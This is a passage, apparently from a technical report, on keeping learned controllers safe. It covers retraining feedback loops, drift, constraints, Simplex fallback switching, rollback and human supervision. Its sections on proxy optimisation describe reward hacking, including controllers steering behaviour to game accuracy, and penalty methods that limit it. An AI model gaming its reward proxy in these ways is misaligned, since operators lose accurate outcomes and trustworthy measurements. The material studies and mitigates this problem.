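The argument for correcting gradually is that the advertiser does not know how strongly costs will respond. If cutting the target by $1 cuts the cost by $2, a full correction overshoots by as much as the original error, and the next one overshoots back. In this example, correcting half the error would bring the cost exactly to the intended level. Google's bidder is also reacting to the late sales data, which makes the response harder to predict.

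Recalibrating in small steps costs more when sales take longer to arrive. Moving from $48 to $40 in four steps of $2, six weeks apart, takes 18 weeks, and at 35 sales a week the advertiser overpays by $2,520 in that time. With two steps of $4, the overpayment would be $840. For a business whose sales arrive within two days, the four steps take only 12 days, so there is little reason to hurry.

### When the model changes its own data

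In these examples the right setting stayed fixed while the operator looked for it, but a deployed model can change it. Performative feedback is a deployed model's effect on the data that the operator later uses to judge or retrain it. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic service that predicts a quick journey attracts drivers to the route, which slows traffic there.

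Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining settles down under such feedback. Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Each round fits a new model to the data that the previous one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z from D(θₜ).

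A stable point is a model that this step returns unchanged. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/L.

Here ε is the most the data distribution can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data determine the best model. L is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the data or the parameters. (The original paper writes β for L.) The condition requires the data to respond only weakly to the model, compared with how firmly they determine it.

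Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ρ = εL/γ. If ρ is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance at least a thousandfold, but if ρ is 0.9, about a third of it may remain. Perdomo and colleagues give examples with ρ at or above 1 in which retraining never settles. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, found the same threshold for gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly each round instead of refitting it. Taking smaller steps does not make gradient descent settle in their counterexamples.

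### Decisions made by threshold

The conditions that guarantee a stable point are much weaker than those retraining needs to reach it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can come true despite its own influence if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. If both lie between 0 and 1, the graph of outcome against forecast is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

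When decisions depend on a threshold, repeated retraining may never settle. Suppose a school gives extra help to any student whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half, and one student will graduate with help but fail without it. If the model predicts 0, the student gets help and graduates. Retrained on that result, the model predicts 1, so the help stops and the student fails. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 for ever, as in a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues.

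Predictions of 0.499 and 0.501 differ by 0.002 but change the outcome from 1 to 0, a ratio of 500. The ratio grows without limit as the two predictions approach one half from either side, so no finite ε can bound it. This problem also arises in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the chance of graduating jumps at such a cutoff.

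When a controller makes decisions about a large population, a small recalibration can change the overall result gradually rather than suddenly. If 1,000 students have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering every score by 0.01 moves only about ten of them across the cutoff. The danger of a sudden change is greatest when many cases have nearly the same score, or when one forecast drives one decision.

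### Stable does not mean good

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers. An operator can check for stability by refitting the model on current data. If the new model does no better, the current one is stable. But the current model has shaped those data, and in general they contain no information about how a very different model would do once deployed.

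When feedback is weak, the stable model is close to the one with the lowest loss after deployment. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Mε/γ, where M bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. However, the lowest-loss model may not be the one the operator should want.

One of their examples, with numbers added, shows why. An event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, plus 0.2 points for each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, because the event then happens 75 per cent of the time. A forecast of 83 per cent has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, even though the event then happens only 77 per cent of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the event more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed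 to learning. If the operator's proxy is accuracy after deployment, a controller can hack it by steering people towards predictable behaviour.

### A model of watch time

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a simpler system in which the feedback can be strong. A video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. A video's average watch time is αf* + βf, where f is the prediction, αf* is the part that comes from the video's own quality, and β is the strength of the feedback.

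The platform retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty δf² on large predictions. For each video, the best prediction is then the average watch time divided by 1 + δ, so

f(t + 1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ).

If predictions settle, they settle at αf*/(1 + δ − β). They converge to this value from any starting point if |β| < 1 + δ, because each round multiplies the remaining distance by β/(1 + δ). The table shows predictions for a video whose quality alone is worth 10 minutes, starting from a prediction of zero.

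| Round | β = 0.5, no penalty | β = 0.5, δ = 1 | β = 1.2, no penalty | β = 1.2, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 6.3 | 22.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 6.6 | 36.4 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 6.6 | 53.7 | 10.9 |
| Final prediction | 20.0 | 6.7 | None | 12.5 |
| Watch time at that prediction | 20.0 | 13.3 | None | 25.0 |

With β = 0.5 and no penalty, the model's prediction stabilises at 20 minutes, and people watch for 20 minutes. An accuracy audit would find no error, even though half the watch time comes from the prominent display and the prediction therefore overstates the video's quality by a factor of two.

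With β = 1.2 and no penalty, the predictions keep growing. In practice, a video's fixed length and the single top position on a page would stop the growth, but the linear model leaves out such limits. A penalty of δ = 1 makes the predictions converge, but to values that are deliberately too low. Once they have converged, people watch for twice as long as the model predicts.

The final predictions rank the videos by quality if the feedback strength β is the same for every video, but they may not if β varies. For example, video A might have a quality worth 10 minutes and β = 0.5, while video B has a quality worth 12 minutes and β = 0.2. Without a penalty, A settles at 20 minutes and B at 15, so the worse video ranks higher. With a penalty of δ = 1 they tie at 6.7, and with δ = 2 B ranks higher, at 4.3 to A's 4.0. A heavier penalty weakens the feedback relative to quality, and for a platform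 that only ranks videos, this matters more than the loss of accuracy.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. In the simplest version, if four-fifths of the training text comes from the previous model and the rest is real, the original model's influence shrinks by a fifth each round, to about a tenth after ten rounds. This calculation ignores sampling error, which can make rare kinds of text disappear.

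### Why slower retraining cures only some feedback

An operator who worries about feedback might move only part of the way to each retrained model. If it moves by a fraction g, and there is no penalty, the prediction changes by

f(t + 1) − f(t) = g(αf* − (1 − β)f(t)).

This correction has an effective gain of g(1 − β), and without delay it converges if that gain is between 0 and 2.

Retraining in partial steps helps when predictions are strongly self-negating. If β is −1.5, full retraining has an effective gain of 2.5, and the predictions swing ever more widely. Moving only halfway to the retrained prediction each time reduces the gain to 1.25, and the predictions converge. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a milder example, in which a high travel-time forecast discourages some drivers from making the trip. If the trip normally takes 30 minutes, rain adds ten and β is −0.5, the stable forecast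 for a rainy day is 36.7 minutes, which proves accurate because some drivers stay away.

With β = 1.2, the effective gain is negative for every g above zero, so each correction makes the error larger. Making only a tenth of the full correction each round slows the error's growth from 20 per cent a round to 2 per cent. This gives the operator more time to notice the problem, but the error keeps growing. Stopping the growth requires either weaker feedback, for example by reducing how much the prediction affects the display, or a penalty.

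### Measuring the feedback from two updates

The choice between these remedies depends on β, and Hardt shows that two consecutive updates are enough to calculate it. For a single video, the ratio of the second change in the prediction to the first is

b = (f₂ − f₁)/(f₁ − f₀),

and then β = (1 + δ)b and αf* = (1 + δ)(f₁ − bf₀). In the last column of the table, the predictions start 0, 5, 8. The ratio is 3/5, so β is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the quality is worth 2 × 5 = 10 minutes. The method works even on predictions that are running away, so the operator does not have to wait to see whether they converge.

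Drift spoils the estimate because the operator cannot distinguish it from feedback. Suppose β = 0.5, there is no penalty, and the quality component rises from 10 to 12 minutes between the two updates, perhaps because a holiday gives people more time. The predictions are then 0, 10 and 17, and the ratio is 0.7. An operator who used this ratio to jump straight to the stable point would predict 33 minutes, but the correct prediction for the new conditions is 24. If the component had risen to 15 minutes, the ratio would have been 1, which would wrongly imply that no stable point exists.

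Without a penalty, the error in the ratio equals the drift divided by the size of the first change, so it is largest when the predictions have nearly settled. If the first change had been from 19 to 19.5 minutes, a drift of half a minute would have raised the ratio from 0.5 to 1.5. The method works best straight after a large change, because the prediction then moves a long way and drift has had little time to accumulate.

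A randomised experiment avoids the problem. The platform could raise the predictions for a random half of its videos by two minutes and leave the rest alone. If watch time in the first half rises by one minute more than in the second, β is 0.5. This works even if other conditions change during the experiment, but the experiment has to last long enough for people to respond, and the platform has to deliberately display some videos too prominently.

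### Mixtures of models

A threshold rule like the school's has no single stable model, so no amount of measurement will find one. Even when a stable model exists, it may be too hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues recently found that if ρ is above 1 by a fixed margin, finding a stable model is PPAD-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving such problems.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the operator choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable to within η if its average loss, on the data it produces, is at most η above that of the best single model on the same data. A learning method's regret is the total loss of the models it deployed, minus the total loss the best fixed model would have had on the data that arrived. The method has no regret if its average regret per round falls towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing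 uniformly at random among all the models such a method has deployed so far gives a mixture that is stable to within the method's average regret.

The result holds however people respond to the models, so it covers thresholds, but it assumes a suitable loss. If the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck, η falls in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. For squared error, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/T.

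Retraining on the whole history instead of the latest round is one such method for squared error. Applied to the school's student, it predicts the average of all outcomes so far. The predictions run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and approach one half. If the school retrained on the latest outcome alone, they would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

In the limit, the student gets help about half the time and the prediction is right on average. This ends the repeated corrections, but it does not make the school's policy good. A fixed prediction of 0.499 would have guaranteed help every year, with a squared error of 0.251, hardly worse than the 0.25 that the mixture approaches. The loss measures only prediction error, not how many students fail unnecessarily. Randomising also means that two identical students may be treated differently, which a school would find harder to defend than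 a video platform would.

### How many deployments it takes

In each round, the operator must deploy a model and watch how people respond. Deployments may be scarce even when data is plentiful. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

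Under the older assumption of weak, smooth feedback, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared deploying a model after every update with making many updates on data from the same deployment before deploying again. Both methods converge. In their experiments, deploying after every update generally did better when the feedback was weak, and waiting did better when it was strong. Waiting can also make the error fall faster per deployment, for example as 1/j² after j deployments, but the data needed between deployments then grow as about j²·², so the tenth interval needs nearly 160 times as much data as the first.

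The newer method of Farina and Perdomo finds a stable mixture in roughly p·log(1/η) deployments, where p is the number of adjustable parameters. It repeatedly rules out part of the range of possible models, like a binary search. The table compares it with no-regret learning for a model with 20 parameters. The figures ignore constants and smaller factors, so only their rough sizes are meaningful.

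| Required accuracy, η | Cutting method | No-regret, squared error | No-regret, any convex loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 138 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The advantage is large only when the operator needs high accuracy. Farina and Perdomo also prove that in that range, with η at most 1/p, no method can use substantially fewer deployments in the worst case.

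Both results assume a convex loss. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, and with billions of parameters the cutting method would need billions of deployments. The theory fits a controller like Meta's, which is a fixed formula with a couple of dozen numbers, better than it fits a language model. The cutting method also assumes that people's response to each model stays fixed. A platform that releases 30 models a year would take three years to make 92 deployments, and few audiences respond the same way for that long.

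If the feedback is weak, the final model does not need to be randomised. When ρ is at most 1 and the other conditions of the original theory hold, averaging the parameters in the mixture gives a stable model, provided the mixture meets a slightly stricter definition of stability. Mixtures from the cutting method meet it. The result covers the borderline case of ρ = 1, which earlier methods could not handle with finite data.

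### Correcting slowly or tracking drift

Small gains and long waits protect against noise, delay and some kinds of feedback, but they also make the operator slow to respond to real change. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected to Deming's demonstration on these grounds. He agreed that active control can increase variation but argued that the situations where this happens are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. Unlike a chemical plant, the funnel in Deming's demonstration stays where the experimenter puts it.

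Adding drift to the earlier calculation shows how the balance shifts. Let the right setting wander at random, moving in each period by an amount with mean zero and variance τ². Without delay, the variance of the setting error becomes

V = (k²σ² + τ²) / (k(2 − k)).

The table gives V as a multiple of the noise variance σ².

| Correction gain, k | No drift | τ² = 0.01σ² | τ² = 0.1σ² | τ² = σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
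| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 5.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

The best gain satisfies k²/(1 − k) = τ²/σ². It is about 0.1 in the second column of results, 0.27 in the third and 0.62 in the last. Never correcting gives the smallest error if nothing drifts, but the error keeps growing if anything does. Full correction is never best when there is any noise, though it does much better than a gain of 0.1 when drift is fast.

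The ratio of drift to noise is hard to measure, but an operator can get some idea of it by checking whether changes from one period to the next tend to reverse. Noise causes reversals because a high week is usually followed by a lower one. The correlation between successive changes is −σ²/(τ² + 2σ²), where τ² is the variance of the drift per period and σ² is the variance of the noise. It ranges from −0.5 for pure noise to zero for pure drift, and is −0.33 when the two variances are equal but −0.48 when τ² is a tenth of σ². A year of weekly results gives the correlation a standard error of very roughly 0.14, so an operator could detect fast drift but could not distinguish slow drift from none. The operator also has to add back its own corrections first, since they also create reversals.

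Retraining on all past data, as the cooling controller did, amounts to a gain that shrinks over time. This is ideal if the relation the model learns is fixed, and it makes the predictions about the school's student settle, but it is a poor way to follow a chiller that is slowly losing efficiency. An operator can limit the history to recent months or give old data less weight, though either adds noise.

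When each change disrupts the controller, for example by restarting a bidder's learning period, making small corrections every week is wasteful. The operator can instead set a dead band, a range of estimated error within which the settings are left alone. *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (2019) applies this to a process with two outputs. It charts the sum and the difference of their standardised deviations, and in its simulated example adjusts the process only when either one goes above 2.78 or below −2.78. An advertiser could similarly ignore estimated overruns below 15 per cent and make one substantial correction when the estimate exceeds that. The estimate should come from several weeks of complete results, because a single week's figure could pass the threshold by chance.

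A steady trend is harder to follow than random drift. If the cost per sale rises by 50 cents a week and the advertiser removes a fraction k of the observed error each week, the error grows until the weekly correction equals the weekly rise, then stays at $0.50/k. With a three-week delay, the highest gain without oscillation is 0.105, so the cost per sale stays about $4.70 above target while the trend lasts. Cutting the delay to one week would allow a gain of 0.25 and reduce the gap to $2. The advertiser could lower the target by an extra 50 cents every week, which removes the gap while the trend continues but creates a new error as soon as it stops.

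## Limits, fallback controllers and rollback

An operator can prepare for faults by restricting what the controller may do and keeping a safer one ready to replace it. These measures can limit the damage even from a fault that nobody has noticed.

### Limits on settings and on sensor readings

The cooling controller's 59 action constraints protected the building more reliably than its 24 observation constraints. An action constraint limits a setting, for example by capping a chiller's temperature setting at 42°F. The controller considered only settings that met all 59, so it could not break one even when its predictions were wrong. The building's management system then ran its own safety checks and could change a setting before passing it to the equipment.

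An observation constraint limits a later sensor reading, such as the highest water temperature over the next 15 minutes. The weather and earlier actions also affect that reading, so the controller could only predict whether a setting would meet the limit. Luo and colleagues considered penalising breaches instead, but found it very hard to choose the size of each penalty.

They made the predictions deliberately pessimistic. The controller's ten neural networks differed only in their random starting weights and in the order of their training data. For an upper limit u, the controller accepted a setting only if

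μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α was 1. With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.6°F, a setting passes if σ is 0.3 but fails if σ is 0.6.

If σ measured the true uncertainty and the errors were normally distributed, a setting that only just passed would still break the limit 16 per cent of the time. Raising α to 2 would cut this to about 2 per cent but rule out more settings that save energy. The real risk may be higher, because the ten networks can all be wrong in the same way. The controller also searches for settings that use little energy, which often means warmer water, so it tends to find settings whose temperature the networks underestimate.

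Limits can also conflict. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the facility managers. In a hypothetical case, one rule might require a flow of at least 1,000 gallons a minute when two chillers run, while another caps the flow at 900 on cool days. No flow setting would satisfy both rules on a cool day with two chillers running. Luo and colleagues discovered such conflicts when the controller sometimes produced no action. They identified the constraints responsible and worked with Trane to fix them. An operator who adds a limit therefore has to decide what happens when the controller cannot meet every limit.

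### What a bid limit costs

A limit worsens performance whenever it blocks a good action. In its guide to Search Ads 360, Google recommends against bid limits in normal use because they can reduce efficiency and conversion rates, but it accepts temporary limits on a volatile strategy, particularly after a large change of settings.

This advice makes sense if high bids are mostly errors at first and mostly justified later. For the simple bidder with a target of $40 per sale, a click with a 10 per cent chance of a sale is worth $4. With a cap of $2.50, the bidder would lose many such clicks to competitors, and with them the customers most likely to buy. But if it has data on only about ten sales from a group whose clicks are worth $2, its bid could easily fall anywhere between $0.76 and $3.24, and the cap would prevent the worst overbids. After about 384 sales, the range narrows to roughly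 $1.80 to $2.20, so the cap no longer helps with this group and still blocks the $4 bids.

The advertiser has less reason to remove the cap if it worries about faults as well as estimation errors. A tracking fault that multiplies recorded sales by ten could raise a $2 bid to $20 at any time, and the advertiser cannot inspect the bidder to rule this out. A loose cap of $8 would limit the damage and affect only clicks with an estimated chance of a sale above 20 per cent. It would not stop a fault that doubled the bid to $4, so the advertiser would still need a budget limit and drift tests.

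Google also earns money from clicks, so it has an interest in discouraging caps. Its guide gives no figures for the lost efficiency. An advertiser with enough sales could measure the loss by capping a random half of its campaigns. It would have to set the cap in the bidding strategy, because strategies that bid separately in each auction ignore manual changes to the maximum bid for a keyword or ad group.

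### Handing control to a simpler system

A fallback controller is a simpler, well-understood controller that takes over when the learned one is stopped. The standard arrangement, which control engineers call the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a trusted controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008) traces this architecture to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

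The decision module has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still prevent harm. The states in which this is possible form the recoverable region. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues identify this region with a barrier certificate, a type of mathematical safety proof, and derive the switching condition from it.

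In an invented example, a clinic must stay below 26°C, its temperature can rise by at most 0.1°C a minute, and the fallback needs 10 minutes to take effect. The temperature could rise by 1°C in that time, so the clinic is recoverable only up to 25°C. If the decision module checks every five minutes, the temperature could rise by another 0.5°C before the next check, so the module has to switch at 24.5°C.

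If the engineers wrongly believed the fallback took effect in five minutes, they would switch at 25°C, and the clinic could reach 26.5°C. If they allowed 20 minutes for it, they would switch at 23.5°C and often interrupt a learned controller that was working well.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce such needless switching. The method calculates recoverable regions in advance for different conditions and for several fallback controllers, then combines the relevant ones during operation. In tests, a wheeled robot following a path under a learned controller stayed safe when faults were introduced. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the control period. A few equations describe such a robot's movement well, but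 nobody has comparable equations for an advertising market or for the users of a chatbot, so operators there have to choose a switching point from experience.

An operator can also intervene without replacing the controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes shielding, which rejects or changes individual unsafe actions. The cooling controller's constraints worked in much the same way. Jäger and colleagues warn that such filters can switch on and off rapidly near a limit, which wears out equipment. Blending the two controllers' actions gives smoother control, but the actions may cancel out, as when one controller steers left around an obstacle, the other steers right, and the average of the two leads straight into it.

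The right fallback depends on the system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule for each application, and that the safe controller often just stops the system. Stopping is usually safe for a slow robot, but a clinic's cooling has to keep running.

In the buildings, the old hand-written rules were both the default and the fallback. The plant followed the learned controller's recommendations only after an operator flipped a switch, and the old rules took over again when the controller had no permitted action or had broken a constraint by too much. A full Simplex system would switch before a breach. Tolerating a small breach is reasonable when it leaves a shop slightly warm, but less so in a clinic.

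Switching back to the old rules could not immediately undo every action either. If the two-hour limit on switching also applied to the old rules, they might have had to wait to restart a chiller that the learned controller had switched off just before demand rose. Luo and colleagues used a hand-written rule for the number of chillers to make learning easier, but the rule also kept one of the least reversible decisions out of the learned model's control.

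### Penalties for leaving a known policy

When engineers cannot list the dangerous situations, they can penalise a controller for behaving differently from a policy they know. Language model developers, for example, commonly reduce the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence between the new and old models' answer probabilities.

*Correlated Proxies* argues for a penalty on the situations a controller reaches as well as on its choice of action in each one, because small changes in action can add up. Suppose a vehicle has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the road at each step under the old policy and a 1 per cent chance under the new one. The KL divergence at each step is only about 0.014, but over 200 steps the chance of leaving the road is 18 per cent under the old policy and 87 per cent under the new one.

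Let μ(s, a) be the share of time that the new policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting less, and let μ₀(s, a) be the same share for the base policy. The proposed penalty is the square root of

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1,

multiplied by a constant. This measure, the chi-squared divergence, punishes rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. If the new policy spends half its time on something the base policy does once in 1,000 steps, that behaviour contributes about 3 to the KL divergence and 250 to χ². If the base policy does it once in a million steps, the contributions are about 7 and 250,000.

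The penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward and G its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. If the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does, then

G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

When the right-hand side is positive, the new policy must be better than the base policy. A weaker correlation requires a larger proxy gain for the same divergence. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that almost none of the penalties that depend only on action probabilities can give a general guarantee of this kind.

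The experiments used three of the simulations from Pan and colleagues, a language model, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The grid's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. For the language model, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. In the glucose task, the proxy was now the cost of insulin and the true reward was the patient's health. The table gives the true reward. Its scale differs between tasks, but higher is always better.

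| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | COVID response | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as for actions | 9.17 |
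| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone. Penalties on actions hardly changed the COVID result and slightly worsened the glucose one. The penalty on situations achieved 86 per cent of the possible improvement for glucose but only 11 per cent for COVID. These results somewhat overstate what an operator could achieve, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which an operator usually cannot do.

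The two types of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives a single reply, because its actions do not affect which prompt it receives. They differ once the model holds a conversation or uses tools, since each action then affects its next input. The penalty on situations is also harder to calculate, because it requires a second network that learns to distinguish the situations reached by the two policies. Errors in that network weaken the protection.

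### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

A method from April 2026 goes further. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. They train the controller to do as well as possible on whichever of these rewards is worst for it. With the same symbols as before, the worst case is

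G = rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

This formula guarantees that the new policy beats the base policy in exactly the same cases as the earlier guarantee, but it gives a more accurate minimum gain. In the invented flattery example, r is 0.61, and choosing the best of ten replies gives g = 1.87 and χ² = 3.53. The minimum gain in true value is 0.20 under the earlier guarantee and 0.32 under the new one, while the actual gain is 0.41. Both stop guaranteeing a gain at 61 replies, exactly where selection becomes worse than sending the first reply. The guarantees are unusually accurate here because the example has only three kinds of reply.

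Liu and colleagues compared their method with the earlier penalty on the same five tasks. They trained their own base policies, so their figures can't be compared with those in the previous table. The worst case is given in standard deviations, with the base policy at 0.

| Task | True reward, base policy | True reward, earlier penalty | True reward, new method | Worst case, earlier penalty | Worst case, new method |
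|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| COVID response | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The new method improved the worst case in all five tasks but earned less true reward than the earlier method in three of them. An operator worried about an unknown flaw in the proxy might accept that trade-off. Part of the improvement came from better training of the network that compares situations. The same training also improved the earlier method's worst case. In the tomato grid, it reached −1.1, slightly better than the new method's.

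The trained controllers all scored below 0 in their worst cases. Leaving the base policy unchanged would score 0, so a perfect solution could never score less. Training therefore did not find the best policy. None of the controllers is guaranteed to beat the base policy.

The worst case can also be unrealistic, since it allows rewards that no operator would want. A second version of the method limits the rewards to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. Liu and colleagues tried this version on two tasks, and its worst case was positive in both, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for COVID. The worst case became slightly negative when the true reward included features missing from training.

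The choice of r matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained controllers with nine values of r in each task except the language model, and only 13 of the 36 controllers beat the base policy on true reward. In the COVID task, every value up to 0.6 gave a worse result than the base policy, even though a low r appears cautious.

An operator can estimate r, the correlation between the proxy and the true outcome, by measuring the true outcome for a sample of the base policy's actions. If 50 independent cases give a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from 0.39 to 0.75, which is too wide to decide between the trained controller and the base policy. The operator should therefore compare the two in an experiment before relying on the trained controller.

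### Staged release

A new controller can start by only making recommendations, as the cooling system did before the plant began to implement them. Engineers can then look for strange choices at no risk to the building. This stage cannot show how the plant would respond to the recommendations. To learn that, the operator has to give the controller some real control, preferably over a small share of decisions.

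Giving a new controller a smaller share of traffic reduces the damage it can do if it is bad, but makes the problem slower to detect. Suppose an advertiser makes 100 sales a day, each recorded seven days later, and a new bidder loses a fifth of the sales it handles. The table shows how long a comparison with the old bidder must run to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss, and how many sales the advertiser loses by then.

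| Share given to the new bidder | Days until the result | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 148 |
| 10% | 29 | 58 |
| 1% | 205 | 41 |

Starting the new bidder at a 10 per cent share instead of half saves 90 sales and makes the trial two weeks longer. Cutting the share to 1 per cent saves only 17 more sales and adds another six months. Even at the smallest share, the comparison needs about 200 sales' worth of evidence from the new bidder, so some loss is unavoidable. A small trial can also miss effects that appear only at full scale, such as competitors changing their bids in response.

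### Returning to an earlier version

Before each release, the operator should store everything needed to restore the previous version. For the cooling controller, this includes the networks, the configuration file that lists the sensors, settings, objective and constraints, and the matching version of the software that passes commands to the equipment. It also includes a record of sensor calibrations, since an older network can make errors when it receives readings from a sensor that was corrected after the network was trained.

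A rollback also needs to cover the training data. If the cooling engineers restored Monday's networks on Wednesday but kept Tuesday's faulty readings, the next daily retraining could bring the fault back. An advertiser can record its conversion goals, attribution model, conversion window and target, but cannot save a copy of Google's bidder.

An operator should return to the old version more readily when a false alarm would do little harm. Given the savings in the trials, a day under the old cooling rules used about 10 to 15 per cent more energy than a day under the learned controller. That extra energy use is minor compared with overheating a clinic, so an automatic trigger can be sensitive. An advertiser who reactivates an old bidding strategy may face another learning period, so they should require stronger evidence before switching back, unless losses reach the limit they set in advance.

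Switching back to the learned controller should be harder than switching to the fallback. A manual restart, like the one in the cooling trials, stops the system from switching back and forth while the fault remains, and gives someone time to find the cause.

Some of a controller's effects remain after the operator restores the old version. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT‑4o, but it could not undo decisions that users had already made on the withdrawn version's advice. An advertiser cannot recover money already spent on bad clicks. Ratings of the withdrawn GPT‑4o version's replies could also teach a later model to flatter people, so operators should label all data with the version that produced it.

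The old version may also perform differently than it used to. A video that a faulty model promoted may have gained a lasting audience, and the restored model's predictions for that video will be wrong. The operator should therefore review a restored controller as carefully as a new one. Keeping the old controller in charge of a small random share of decisions provides recent evidence of how well it works, as the alternating days did in the cooling trials.

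## Human supervisors and the rules for changing a learned system

A fallback controller or a rollback helps only if someone uses it at the right moment. That person usually spends most of the working day watching a controller that operates correctly, which prepares them poorly for a failure.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating a process can make its operators' work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators an arbitrary collection of the rest. When the automatic system fails, the operator who takes over needs more skill than usual because the process is behaving abnormally, but has had less practice than before automation.

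If a cooling plant needs a manual takeover four times a year and five engineers share the shifts, each engineer handles one about every 15 months. If better software cuts takeovers to one a year, each engineer handles one about every five years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The skill that fades is largely a sense of how strongly to act, and when. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it oscillate around the target. An engineer who is out of practice may therefore correct too much and too soon, and then not know whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant, and someone responding to an alarm has no time to get a feel for it. Bainbridge noted that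 operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do so.

Monitoring is also difficult because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms are therefore needed, and somebody has to notice when one is broken. Having operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer also decides faster and from more data than a person can, the supervisor can judge only whether its decisions look broadly acceptable; an advertiser, for example, could not review a bidder's choices in every auction.

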